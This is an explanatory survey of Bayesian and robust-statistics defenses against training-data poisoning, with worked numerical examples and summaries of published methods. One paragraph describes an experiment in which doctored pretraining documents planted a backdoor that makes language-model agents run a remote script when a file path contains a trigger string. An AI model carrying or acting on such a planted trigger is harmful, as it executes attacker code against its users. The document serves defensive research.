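# Bayesian and robust-statistics defenses against training-data poisoning by uncertain attackers

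## What poisoning is, and what the defender does not know

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a language model learns from text that its developer has gathered, much of it from the open web. A poisoner adds, changes, copies or deletes some of these examples to change how the model behaves. The poisoner needs no access to the finished model, and often none to the developer's computers. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) finds that a language model can be poisoned at every stage of training, through the half-curated web text used in pre-training, the much smaller sets of worked examples used in fine-tuning, and the human ratings used to adjust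 the model afterwards.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion manipulates the inputs of a model already in use. For example, a spammer can poison a filter by getting it to learn from mislabeled messages, or evade a finished filter, without changing it, by rewording a message until it gets through. NIST also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, for instance by sending false updates to a model that many parties train together.

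### Means, aims and knowledge

Adding records is usually the easiest way to poison training data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can send corrupted samples straight to a system that keeps learning from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, or can leave them on the web for someone to collect. Altering records that the defender already holds is harder, and Lu and colleagues think it less realistic, because the attacker must first get into the database. Altering records is easier when the dataset is public. *Diversity Matters* (2026) studies an attacker who picks records from a released dataset, stamps a pattern on them and changes their labels, but has no influence over how the victim then trains.

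Copying or deleting honest records is a less obvious form of poisoning because it leaves no false record behind. It works by increasing or decreasing the weight those records carry. Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the content and somebody else labels it. For example, an attacker can submit files to a malware-scanning service, where antivirus software labels them.

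An attacker's crudest aim is indiscriminate damage, which means making the model do badly on everything. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter called SpamBayes useless. According to NIST, their attack filled spam with long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail, so the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. They then attacked the same filter to stop victims from receiving particular emails. This is targeted poisoning, which changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs and ideally leaves its other predictions unchanged.

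A backdoor is a hidden rule that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The attacker plants the rule during training and supplies the trigger later, once the model is in use. The news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网, November 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic. They pretrained language models on text that included some doctored documents, among them the notes that programmers attach to code changes. The documents taught the models to produce a command that runs a remote script whenever a file path contains the string "anthropic". The researchers then used entirely clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer's command line. The rule survived this training, and its recorded rate of false activation on ordinary requests was 0.0%.

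Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training procedure, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) think that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge unless they are insiders, and that gray-box attacks are the usual kind in security work. Researchers still test defenses against white-box attacks because a defense that survives a fully informed attacker should survive a less informed one. Less informed attacks can be much weaker. Lu and colleagues found that attacks using only the training data are weak and often fail against deep neural networks.

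Statisticians make a related distinction based only on whether the adversary sees the clean sample. An adaptive adversary sees it before choosing which records to corrupt and how, while an oblivious adversary must choose without seeing it.

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein (2018), of Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". These reports become training labels, and the spammers hope to shift the filter's boundary between good mail and bad. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the terms above, the spammers were outsiders who altered labels to get their own mail delivered.

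### Whether, how much and what for

In that case, Google's staff could see that an attack was under way and could guess its purpose from who stood to profit. A defender often lacks some or all of this information, and having one part does not supply the rest.

The most basic thing a defender may not know is whether there is an attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, includes a setting in which the defender has the model, the training algorithm and every training record, but does not know whether the data is poisoned. Testing the finished model reveals only some attacks. According to NIST, indiscriminate damage usually shows up in standard accuracy figures. A backdoor that never misfires on ordinary requests does not affect those figures, and a targeted attack shows up only if the test set happens to include the target.

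The usual measure of an attack's size is the contamination fraction ε, the share of the training data that does not come from the clean source. (Lu and colleagues instead divide the number of poisoned records by the number of clean ones, so 10 poisoned records among 90 clean ones give 0.11 in their notation and 0.10 here.) A defender can rarely observe ε and so tends to assume an upper limit. For example, NIST mentions an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that malicious records made up less than 2% of the data. If that assumption is wrong, anything the designers derived from it may be wrong too.

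The attacker's purpose is often the hardest thing to work out. Rios Insua and colleagues list goals ranging from money to damaged reputations to deaths. Protest is another. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described an online movement whose members feed corrupted material to future AI systems in the hope of making them useless. Someone planting a backdoor has nearly the opposite aim, because they need the model to work well enough that people keep using it.

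Even a thorough investigation can leave the attacker's purpose unknown. Somebody uploaded many mutated versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples. The investigators found that all the samples had the same compile time, and they identified the tool that had produced the variants, some of which would not run. Yet the vulnerability database AVID (2023) attributes the work only to "someone". NIST treats the case as an attempt to get that ransomware family misclassified, but this leaves open who wanted that and why.

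### A contaminated sample

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of bad data that many of the defenses still start from. In words: each record comes from the clean source with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it comes from some other source about which the analyst assumes nothing. In symbols, each record X is an independent draw from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution and Q is arbitrary. The defender's unknowns map onto this quite neatly. Whether there is an attack is the question whether ε is above zero, and the attack's size is ε itself. Its purpose enters through Q, because an attacker with a particular goal will prefer some kinds of poison to others.

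Suppose a defender has 100 scores and wants to estimate θ, whose true value is 0. Ninety of the scores are clean draws from Normal(θ, 1), the bell curve with center θ and standard deviation 1. The other 10 are poison, so ε is 0.10. (Under Huber's model the number of poisoned scores would vary, with a standard deviation of 3, but fixing it at 10 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Loud poison puts all 10 scores at 6, while quiet poison puts them at 1.5. A real attacker would scatter the values a little, since ten identical scores look odd, but this hardly changes the results.

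Ignoring sampling noise, the 90 clean scores average 0, so the plain mean of all 100 moves to

- (90 × 0 + 10 × 6) / 100 = 0.60 under loud poison, and
- (90 × 0 + 10 × 1.5) / 100 = 0.15 under quiet poison.

Poison at 6 does four times as much damage as poison at 1.5, but it is far easier to spot. An honest score of 6 or more turns up about once in a billion draws, while about six of the 90 honest scores will lie above 1.5 anyway. Huber's model does not limit the attacker to these two values. Poison at 600 would move the mean to 60, and even a single unbounded record can move the plain mean as far as the attacker likes.

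Huber's model describes an oblivious adversary, whose poison from Q does not depend on which clean records were drawn. It therefore leaves out attacks that target particular clean records, and it cannot represent deletion. Such attacks can have a noticeable effect even though they leave only clean values in the data. Starting from 100 clean scores, deleting the ten highest moves the mean to about −0.2, which is further than quiet poison moves it. Copying the ten highest instead moves the mean to about 0.16.

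### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Bayesian statistics handles unknowns by putting probabilities on them. The prior is the probability distribution over θ before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the data for each value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after taking the data into account:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

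The posterior can be badly wrong if the likelihood is wrong. Suppose the defender starts with a flat prior, which gives every value of θ equal weight, and treats all 100 scores as clean draws from Normal(θ, 1). The posterior is then a bell curve centered on the plain mean, with standard deviation 0.1. Under loud poison, it puts 95% of its probability between 0.40 and 0.80. The true value, 0, is far outside that range, and the narrow spread gives the defender no sign of the error.

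To choose an action, the defender needs both a posterior and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action would be in each state of the world. The expected loss of an action is its average loss, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and the Bayes action is the one with the smallest expected loss (equivalently, the highest expected utility). The main alternative, the minimax defense, ignores the probabilities. The defender lists the attacks that an attacker could carry out, finds the largest loss they could cause under each defense, and picks the defense for which this largest loss is smallest.

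The two rules can disagree sharply. For example, a defender might receive only the mean of the 100 scores and have to subtract a fixed correction from it. The mean is too high by 0 if there is no attack, 0.15 if the poison is quiet and 0.60 if it is loud. The defender gives these cases probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is the squared error in the estimate of θ, again ignoring sampling noise.

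| Correction | Loss, no attack | Loss, quiet | Loss, loud | Expected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.360 | 0.045 | 0.360 |
| 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.031 | 0.230 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.090 |

The Bayes action is to subtract 0.12, the average shift under the defender's probabilities. The minimax action is to subtract 0.30, halfway between the smallest and largest shifts. Minimax cuts the worst-case loss by more than half, but its expected loss is about twice that of the Bayes action and higher than that of doing nothing.

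Which correction is better depends on how much the defender trusts the probabilities. If the true probability of loud poison is above about 27%, and the other two cases keep their relative odds, the minimax correction also has the lower expected loss. An attacker who only wants the estimate to be wrong, and who knows that the defender will subtract 0.12, will always choose loud poison. But minimax is sensitive to the list of permitted attacks. Adding poison at 60 to the list raises the minimax correction from 0.30 to 3, which would make the estimate badly wrong in every case the defender thought likely.

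Real defenders see the individual scores and can do much better than subtracting a constant. They have roughly four approaches. Robust statisticians fix a ceiling on ε and look for estimators whose error stays small whatever Q the attacker picks. Some Bayesians change the likelihood so that no single record, honest or poisoned, can pull the posterior far. Others infer which records are poisoned together with θ. Users of adversarial risk analysis put probabilities on the attacker's goals, beliefs and abilities, and forecast the poison from those. Proponents of these approaches disagree about how much a defender should assume about the attacker, and in particular about whether uncertain beliefs about the attacker's goals can protect a model better than a guarantee that doesn't use them.

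## Guarding against the worst use of a fixed fraction of the data

A worst-case guarantee requires no assumptions about who the attacker is or what they want. As long as ε stays below the assumed ceiling, the same limit on damage applies to a spammer who wants mail delivered, a protester who wants to ruin the model, and an attacker whose aim the defender never considered. The limit holds even if the attacker has read the defender's code.

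Defenders have to assume something about the clean data instead, and they have to prepare for attacks that may never come. Both drawbacks appear even in the simplest problem, estimating a single average.

### What the adversary may do

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) classifies adversaries by whether they are oblivious or adaptive, and by whether they can only add poison or can also remove clean records. Robust statisticians mostly work with three versions of the threat.

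- Huber's adversary is oblivious and can only add poison.
- A stronger oblivious adversary can remove clean records too, though still blindly. Formally, this adversary replaces P with any distribution whose total variation distance from P is at most ε. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)
- An adaptive adversary can remove up to εn of the n clean records and put anything at all in their place.

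Someone who posts doctored text on the web is close to Huber's adversary, while an intruder with write access to the defender's database has the adaptive adversary's powers. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) proved in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the adaptive adversary can imitate any oblivious one. A guarantee against the adaptive adversary therefore covers all three.

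### The best accuracy anyone can guarantee

Contamination puts a floor under the error, and more data does not lower it. To see why, take two possible clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, at total variation distance t. In some regions P₁ puts more probability than P₂, and the excess adds up to t. In other regions P₂ has the excess, which also adds up to t. If the truth is P₁, the adversary can put poison where P₂ has its excess. If the truth is P₂, the adversary does the reverse. The aim is to choose poison distributions Q₁ and Q₂ so that

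(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

The clean parts make up only 1 − ε of the data, so the gap to fill has size (1 − ε)t. The adversary has poison of total size ε to fill it with. This is enough whenever (1 − ε)t ≤ ε, or in other words

t ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The defender then gets data from the same distribution in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half the distance between the two true values in at least one of the cases.

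For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With ε = 0.1, the threshold ε/(1 − ε) is 0.111. The total variation distance equals this threshold when Φ(Δ/2) = 0.556, so Δ/2 is about 0.14. No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 at this level of contamination, even with unlimited data.

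The median reaches this floor. In the example with 90 clean scores centered on 0 and 10 poisoned ones, all the poison lies above the median, so 50 of the 90 clean scores lie below it. Since 50/90 = 0.556, the median is again 0.14. It is the same for loud poison at 6, quiet poison at 1.5, or poison at 600, whereas the plain mean's error grows without limit as the poison moves farther out.

Against quiet poison, though, the median offers almost no improvement, because the plain mean is off by only 0.15. Sampling noise makes the median worse than the mean here, since the median uses the clean scores less efficiently. With noise included, the typical errors (root mean square) are roughly as follows.

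| Estimator | No attack | Quiet poison | Loud poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A defender who switches to the median does slightly worse in the first two cases and much better in the third. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how likely loud poison is and how attackers respond. Once the defender uses the median, an attacker gains nothing by making poison louder.

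An adversary who can also remove records can move the median further. Given 100 clean scores, the adversary can replace the ten lowest with ten high ones, which moves the median to about 0.25. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error against this adversary either.

All these figures assume that the clean scores are normal. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the floor rises as the defender assumes less. It is of order ε for normal data, and of order ε√log(1/ε) if the defender knows only that the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the floor is of order √ε, which is ten times as large as ε when ε = 0.01. This is because a few clean but extreme records can then account for much of the mean, and an adversary can imitate or erase them. A worst-case guarantee therefore covers a very general attacker only under quite specific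 assumptions about the clean data. Some assumption is unavoidable, since Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions for which an adversary can erase all information about the mean.

### Why the median fails in many dimensions

Real training records contain many numbers. A small grayscale image of a digit has 784, and a review can have tens of thousands if each number is the count of one word. The median works badly on such records when taken separately for each number, or coordinate, which is the obvious way to extend it.

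Suppose a defender has 10,000 records of 100 scores each. In the 9,000 clean records, every score is an independent draw from Normal(0, 1). In the 1,000 poisoned records, every score is 1, give or take a little scatter. A score of 1 is not unusual, and the poisoned records lie about √(100 × 1²) = 10 from the center, as does a typical clean record. Yet the median of each of the 100 scores is too high by 0.14, which gives a combined error of 0.14 × √100 = 1.4. The plain mean does better here, with an error of 0.1 in each coordinate and 1.0 overall. The medians' combined error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, d, so with 10,000 coordinates it would be 14.

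This growth is a fault of the method, since the floor on the error does not rise with d. In 1975 John Tukey proposed a median that considers the data from every direction and has an error of order ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records, is easy to compute but can still have an error of order ε√d. No known estimator was both fast and accurate in high dimensions until 2016, when two groups independently developed estimators that were.

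### The spectral filter

Both solutions start from the observation that a defender need not find every poisoned record. Records that push the mean in different directions largely cancel out. Poison does serious damage only when many records push the same way, and this leaves a trace in the variance. If a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction, the poisoned records must lie about δ/ε out along it on average. They therefore add roughly

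ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction.

In the 100-score records, the poison moves the mean by 1.0 along the diagonal, the direction in which all scores rise together, and raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 9.9. Checking the variance of each score separately would not reveal this increase, since each variance is 0.99. The defender can find the right direction with a standard calculation, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This matrix holds the variance of the data along every direction, and its top eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance.

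The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this in a loop. In its basic form it assumes that the clean data are normal with variance 1 in every direction:

1. Discard any records that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the records that remain.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
4. If the difference is no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
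5. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more records than a normal distribution would put there, and remove all of them.
6. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the first pass finds the diagonal direction. The poisoned records lie about 9 from the sample mean along it, while nearly all the clean ones lie within 5. A cutoff between those distances removes the poisoned records and almost no clean ones. The second pass finds no direction with much excess variance, so the loop ends. The remaining error is about 0.1, which is ordinary sampling noise for 9,000 records of this size.

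Attackers can spread their poison over several directions or mix it into the tails of the clean data, which makes the filter take more passes and discard some clean records. The proof requires only that each pass remove more poisoned records than clean ones. Eventually either the poison is gone or what remains has too little variance to matter.

The final error is of order ε√log(1/ε) in any number of dimensions d, even against an adaptive adversary. This requires about d/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the error, so a defender can't get a numerical error bound from it. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a more elaborate filter reduces the error to order ε in Huber's model. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on ε√log(1/ε) against adaptive adversaries.

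Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, make different use of the trace that poison leaves in the variance. Their algorithm first discards records far from the center, or gives them less weight if the data are less regular. It then splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half it accepts the plain mean, because poison that had moved the mean there would have raised the variance. It repeats the procedure in the high-variance half until one direction is left, where it takes the median. The error is of order ε√log d, which grows slowly with the dimension d. For 10,000 coordinates, √log d is about 3, while √d is 100. The method also works for distributions that are far from normal, as long as the fourth moments are bounded, although the error is then of order ε^(3/4)√log d. Lai and colleagues report that it took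 no more than a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 records with 500 coordinates.

Neither method tries to remove poison that raises the variance only slightly. In the one-dimensional example, poison at 1.5 raises the variance of the 100 scores from 1 to 1.10. The excess of 0.10 is below ε log(1/ε), which is 0.23, so a filter with its threshold near that value would remove nothing and return the plain mean, which has an error of 0.15. By the worst-case standard this is a success, since no method can guarantee an error below 0.14.

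### From averages to trained models: SEVER and TRIM

Estimating a mean is a simple case of training a model. The mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the records, and training a model means searching for the parameters with the smallest average loss. Diakonikolas and Kane use this connection to show that almost any robust mean estimator can be a component of a robust training method.

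The spectral filter can be applied to model training by running it on each record's gradient instead of on the record itself. The gradient of the loss on a record gives the direction and strength with which that record would change the model's parameters, and training stops when these gradients average to zero. To shift the fitted model with few records, an attacker needs poisoned records whose gradients are large and point the same way, which is the pattern the filter is designed to find.

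SEVER, by Diakonikolas and another group of colleagues, applies the filter in this way:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute every record's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat until no direction stands out.

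Because SEVER needs only gradients, a defender can wrap it around many existing training procedures. It also filters records by their effect on the model, so it keeps a bizarre image that hardly moves the parameters but may remove a normal-looking record whose gradient is large and coordinated with those of other records.

TRIM, by Jagielski and colleagues, is simpler and deals with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an iterative search for the subset of the training data with the smallest loss. If the defender thinks a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, TRIM fits a model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of records with the smallest errors, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the selection no longer changes. Neither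 refitting the model nor reselecting the records can raise the loss on the selected records, so the procedure eventually stops, though not necessarily at the best subset.

TRIM's weakness shows up on the 100 scores if one treats the mean as a regression without inputs. At each round, TRIM drops the ten scores furthest from the current estimate. Under loud poison, the first round removes all ten poisoned scores, and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0. Under quiet poison, the first estimate is 0.15, and the poison at 1.5 is not among the ten furthest scores. TRIM drops honest scores instead, mostly low ones, which pulls the estimate up. It settles at about 0.25 after a few rounds, so the defender would have done better with the plain mean. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested defenses on regression with stealthy poison and report that some likewise did worse than no defense. They accept that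 methods such as SEVER have provable guarantees, but argue that the assumptions behind those guarantees usually fail when attackers also try to avoid detection.

### Certificates for a given filter

Robust statistics gives error rates for idealized data. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang sought numerical results for real datasets. They considered a defender who discards every example outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest, and asked how much damage any attack could do with all its poison inside that region.

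Their bound takes three steps. With enough data, a classifier's loss on new examples is close to its average loss on the clean training examples. Since losses are never negative, this is at most the loss on clean and poisoned examples together. Finally, if the filter removes nothing important from the clean data, the defender's classifier is nearly the one that minimizes this combined loss. The worst attack is then the one that makes the smallest achievable combined loss as large as possible. Steinhardt and colleagues bound this quantity by

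min over models of [clean loss + a × (largest loss on any permitted point)]

where a is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. For any fixed model, the most harmful poison consists of copies of a single point, the permitted point on which that model does worst.

An algorithm computes the bound by alternating between finding the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce its combined loss on that point and the clean data. The smallest combined loss the algorithm finds is an upper limit on the damage. The worst points it finds also form a usable attack, whose damage often comes close to this limit.

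The main experiments used a filter that discards examples too far from the center of their class. One version of the filter used the true centers, and the other estimated them from the poisoned data. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains 25,000 reviews.

| Dataset | Centers used by the filter | Poison per 100 clean examples | Test error under attack | Certified limit |
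|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30 | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30 | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | True | 3 | 23% (12% without poison) | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30 | 40% | – |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30 | 22% | – |

Thirty poisoned examples per 100 clean ones means an ε of 0.23, so the first two results are strong. On IMDB, by contrast, an ε of just 0.03 nearly doubled the error, even though the filter was based on the true data distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 different words in the reviews, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favorable. These words give an attacker a lot of room within the region the filter permits, while the centers of the two classes lie close together.

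The last two rows show what happens when the attacker can also corrupt the filter. The poisoned examples shift the estimated centers toward themselves, which changes which examples the filter permits. With at most 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the method could still certify both image datasets. At 30 per 100, the filter largely failed. A natural remedy is to estimate the centers robustly.

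These certificates are now mainly of historical interest. They apply to linear classifiers with convex losses, whose training has no bad local minimum for an attacker to exploit, and therefore not to neural networks. Computing a certificate also requires clean data, so it can help defenders compare filters at the design stage but cannot guarantee the performance of a model trained on data of unknown quality. The 2017 bound also covers only average loss, so a classifier that gets 96% of its inputs right satisfies it even if the errors include the one email the attacker cared about. Worst-case guarantees hold for every attacker goal only if the quantity the defender bounds captures every kind of harm.

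### When ε is unknown

The usual objection to these defenses is that the defender doesn't know ε. The median doesn't require a value for it, but the spectral filter and TRIM do. Their guarantees no longer hold if the value is too low, and are weaker than necessary if it is too high.

For estimation, the objection has a good answer. Diakonikolas and colleagues already remarked that a defender could run their algorithm for a range of values and pick among the results. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, turned this into a general recipe. The defender runs a robust estimator with several guesses for ε. Each run comes with an error bound that holds if the guess is high enough, so it gives an interval that should contain the truth. For example, the results might be

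- 0.10 to 0.50 for a guess of 0.20
- 0.12 to 0.32 for a guess of 0.10
- 0.15 to 0.25 for a guess of 0.05
- 0.37 to 0.43 for a guess of 0.025.

The first three intervals overlap, but the fourth does not overlap the third. The defender therefore stops at 0.05 and picks any point between 0.15 and 0.25. Every guess at or above the true ε gives an interval that contains the truth, so these intervals all overlap and the defender never stops above the true ε. The chosen point then lies in the same interval as the truth, and its error is at most twice the error bound of a defender who knew ε. In high dimensions, where finding a common point can be hard, a variant that only compares pairs of estimates has an error of at most three times that bound.

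In practice, the choice of assumed corruption level may matter even less. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tests robust mean estimators on data with a true corruption level of 0.20, using assumed levels from 0.01 to 0.46. Most estimators performed almost identically throughout, but one, PGD, got worse when the assumed level was too low. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, by contrast, complain that most regression defenses require the poisoned fraction as an input and that a wrong value can harm both poisoned and clean models. The two views do not directly conflict, since one concerns averages and the other regression.

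Jain and colleagues point out that the recipe fails if the spread of the clean data is also unknown. Suppose 90 of 100 numbers are 0 and the other ten are 21. The clean source may always produce 0, in which case the ten are poison and the true mean is 0. But all 100 numbers may instead be clean, with a true mean of 2.1, and the data can't show which case is correct.

Not knowing ε does much more harm when the defender wants to know how far off the estimate might be. If ε is known, the shortest possible confidence interval for the center of a normal distribution has a width of order 1/√n + ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, proved that if the defender knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the best possible width is of order

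1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)

The first term remains even if the data are clean. Going from 100 records to a million divides 1/√n by 100, but divides 1/√log n by only about 1.7. Suspecting that the data are poisoned is enough to cause this slower decrease.

Clean data centered on 0 look almost the same as data centered slightly higher with a little poison on the low side. The two differ mainly far out on the high side, where the second source should produce somewhat more extreme scores, and poison could not explain their absence. But a sample of n normal scores reaches only about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the center, which is 3.0 for 100 scores and 5.3 for a million, so extra data adds very little evidence for telling the two apart. For the same reason, nobody can estimate ε from the data alone, and any method that estimates it, including a Bayesian one, has to assume something about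 the poison.

Luo and Gao also construct an adaptive interval that achieves the best rate, but it improves on assuming the ceiling only for very large samples. For a million clean records, their formula gives a 95% interval about 0.9 wide. The cruder interval that centers on the median and always assumes ε = 0.05 is about 0.26 wide, by their error bound. The textbook interval, which assumes no poison, is 0.004 wide. At realistic sample sizes, a defender with a credible ceiling on ε would do better to assume that ceiling than to use the adaptive interval.

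Later work has found similar difficulties in other problems. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) shows that an unknown ε also makes intervals for a proportion fundamentally harder to construct. The problem is somewhat easier against weaker adversaries. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) shows that when contamination affects only the noise in a regression, estimates can approach the truth as data accumulate even if ε is close to 1, although turning the usual error bounds into intervals still requires knowing ε. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study an adversary who can shift the true value behind some records but cannot control the measurement noise then added to every record. If the size of that noise is also unknown, no interval that adapts to ε can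 shrink faster than n^(−1/8). Halving the width of such an interval takes at least 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the textbook interval.

The newest paper, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026), shows that in d dimensions the loss of statistical precision is much the same as for a single number, with n/d in place of n. It also identifies a computational difficulty that estimation does not have. Its lower bound covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as many standard methods do. To get a confidence region with a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either a number of records that grows like d to a power proportional to m, or exponentially many queries. Halving the diameter quadruples m, so a problem that took 10,000 records could take 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶.

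## Likelihoods that limit the influence of any record

Many Bayesians would defend against poisoning by changing the likelihood so that no single record can dominate the posterior. They hold that the defender then does not need a model of the attacker or even an upper bound on ε. Attackers gain little by submitting an extreme record, whatever their goal, and the defender still gets a full probability distribution over θ.

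### Why one record can outweigh many

The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the likelihoods of its records, so its log-likelihood is the sum of theirs. Under Normal(θ, 1), a record y contributes −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant. This contribution has no lower limit, so even a small shift of θ toward a distant record greatly increases that record's contribution.

With the 90 clean scores averaging 0 and the ten loud ones at 6, moving θ from 0 to 0.6 lowers the log-likelihood of the clean scores by 90 × 0.6²/2 = 16.2 and raises that of the poisoned scores by 10 × (6² − 5.4²)/2 = 34.2. The net gain is 18, so under the posterior θ = 0.6 is about e¹⁸, or 66 million, times as probable as the true value of 0. With quiet poison at 1.5, the shift is to θ = 0.15, which is only about three times as probable as the true value. A single score of 600 among 99 clean ones would move the center of the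 posterior to 6.

An ordinary prior barely limits the influence of a poisoned record. In *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025) analyze a Normal(0, 1) prior, for which the posterior mean is the sum of the scores divided by n + 1. Under loud poison, the posterior mean is 0.59, compared with 0.60 without the prior, and an attacker can still move it arbitrarily far with one record.

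### Heavier tails

The oldest remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, which gives extreme records more probability. The Laplace distribution, whose log-likelihood falls in proportion to |y − θ|, gives a posterior centered near the median. The Cauchy distribution has still heavier tails, and its log-likelihood falls only as log(1 + (y − θ)²). Its estimate gives a score 6 away from θ 1/37 of the weight of a score at θ. Again ignoring sampling noise, loud poison moves the Cauchy estimate by about 0.05 and quiet poison by about 0.16.

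Heavy-tailed likelihoods work well for estimating a single average. In *General Robust Bayes Pseudo-Posteriors*, Ghosh, Majumder and Basu (2017) object that a suitable heavy-tailed version of a complicated model may not be available. They add that heavy tails don't help a defender who wants to keep a light-tailed model that describes the clean data well.

Contaminated priors, despite the similar name, address errors in the prior rather than in the data. Berger and Berliner studied them in 1986, and *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) lists them among the strategies that modify the prior. The analyst replaces a prior π₀ with (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where q is some other distribution, and checks how much the conclusions depend on q. The formula is Huber's, but here ε is the analyst's doubt about the prior, not the share of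 bad records. Extreme poisoned records make the posterior wrong even under a flat prior, where there is no mistaken prior belief to correct.

### Tempering and coarsening

Another option is to trust the whole dataset less. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that the recorded data are merely close to what the clean source produced. An ordinary posterior conditions on the model having generated exactly these records. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model having generated some dataset within a distance R of them, where the distance is relative entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Because a defender rarely knows R, they give it an exponential prior with mean 1/k. The result is approximately

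p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)^ζ, with ζ = 1/(1 + n/k)

Tempering a likelihood means raising it to a power below 1. Here it has the same effect as reducing the sample size from n to nζ, which never exceeds k.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. They set k = 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about 0.02. In their simulation the coin was fair, but corruption made heads come up 51% of the time. As tosses accumulated, the ordinary posterior probability of a fair coin fell to zero, while the coarsened one stayed high. When heads came up 56% of the time, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also came to favor a biased coin.

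A coarsened posterior never narrows to a point, no matter how much data arrives. This is appropriate because contamination sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. Miller and Dunson concede that the posterior can be wider than desired if there is less corruption than the defender expected.

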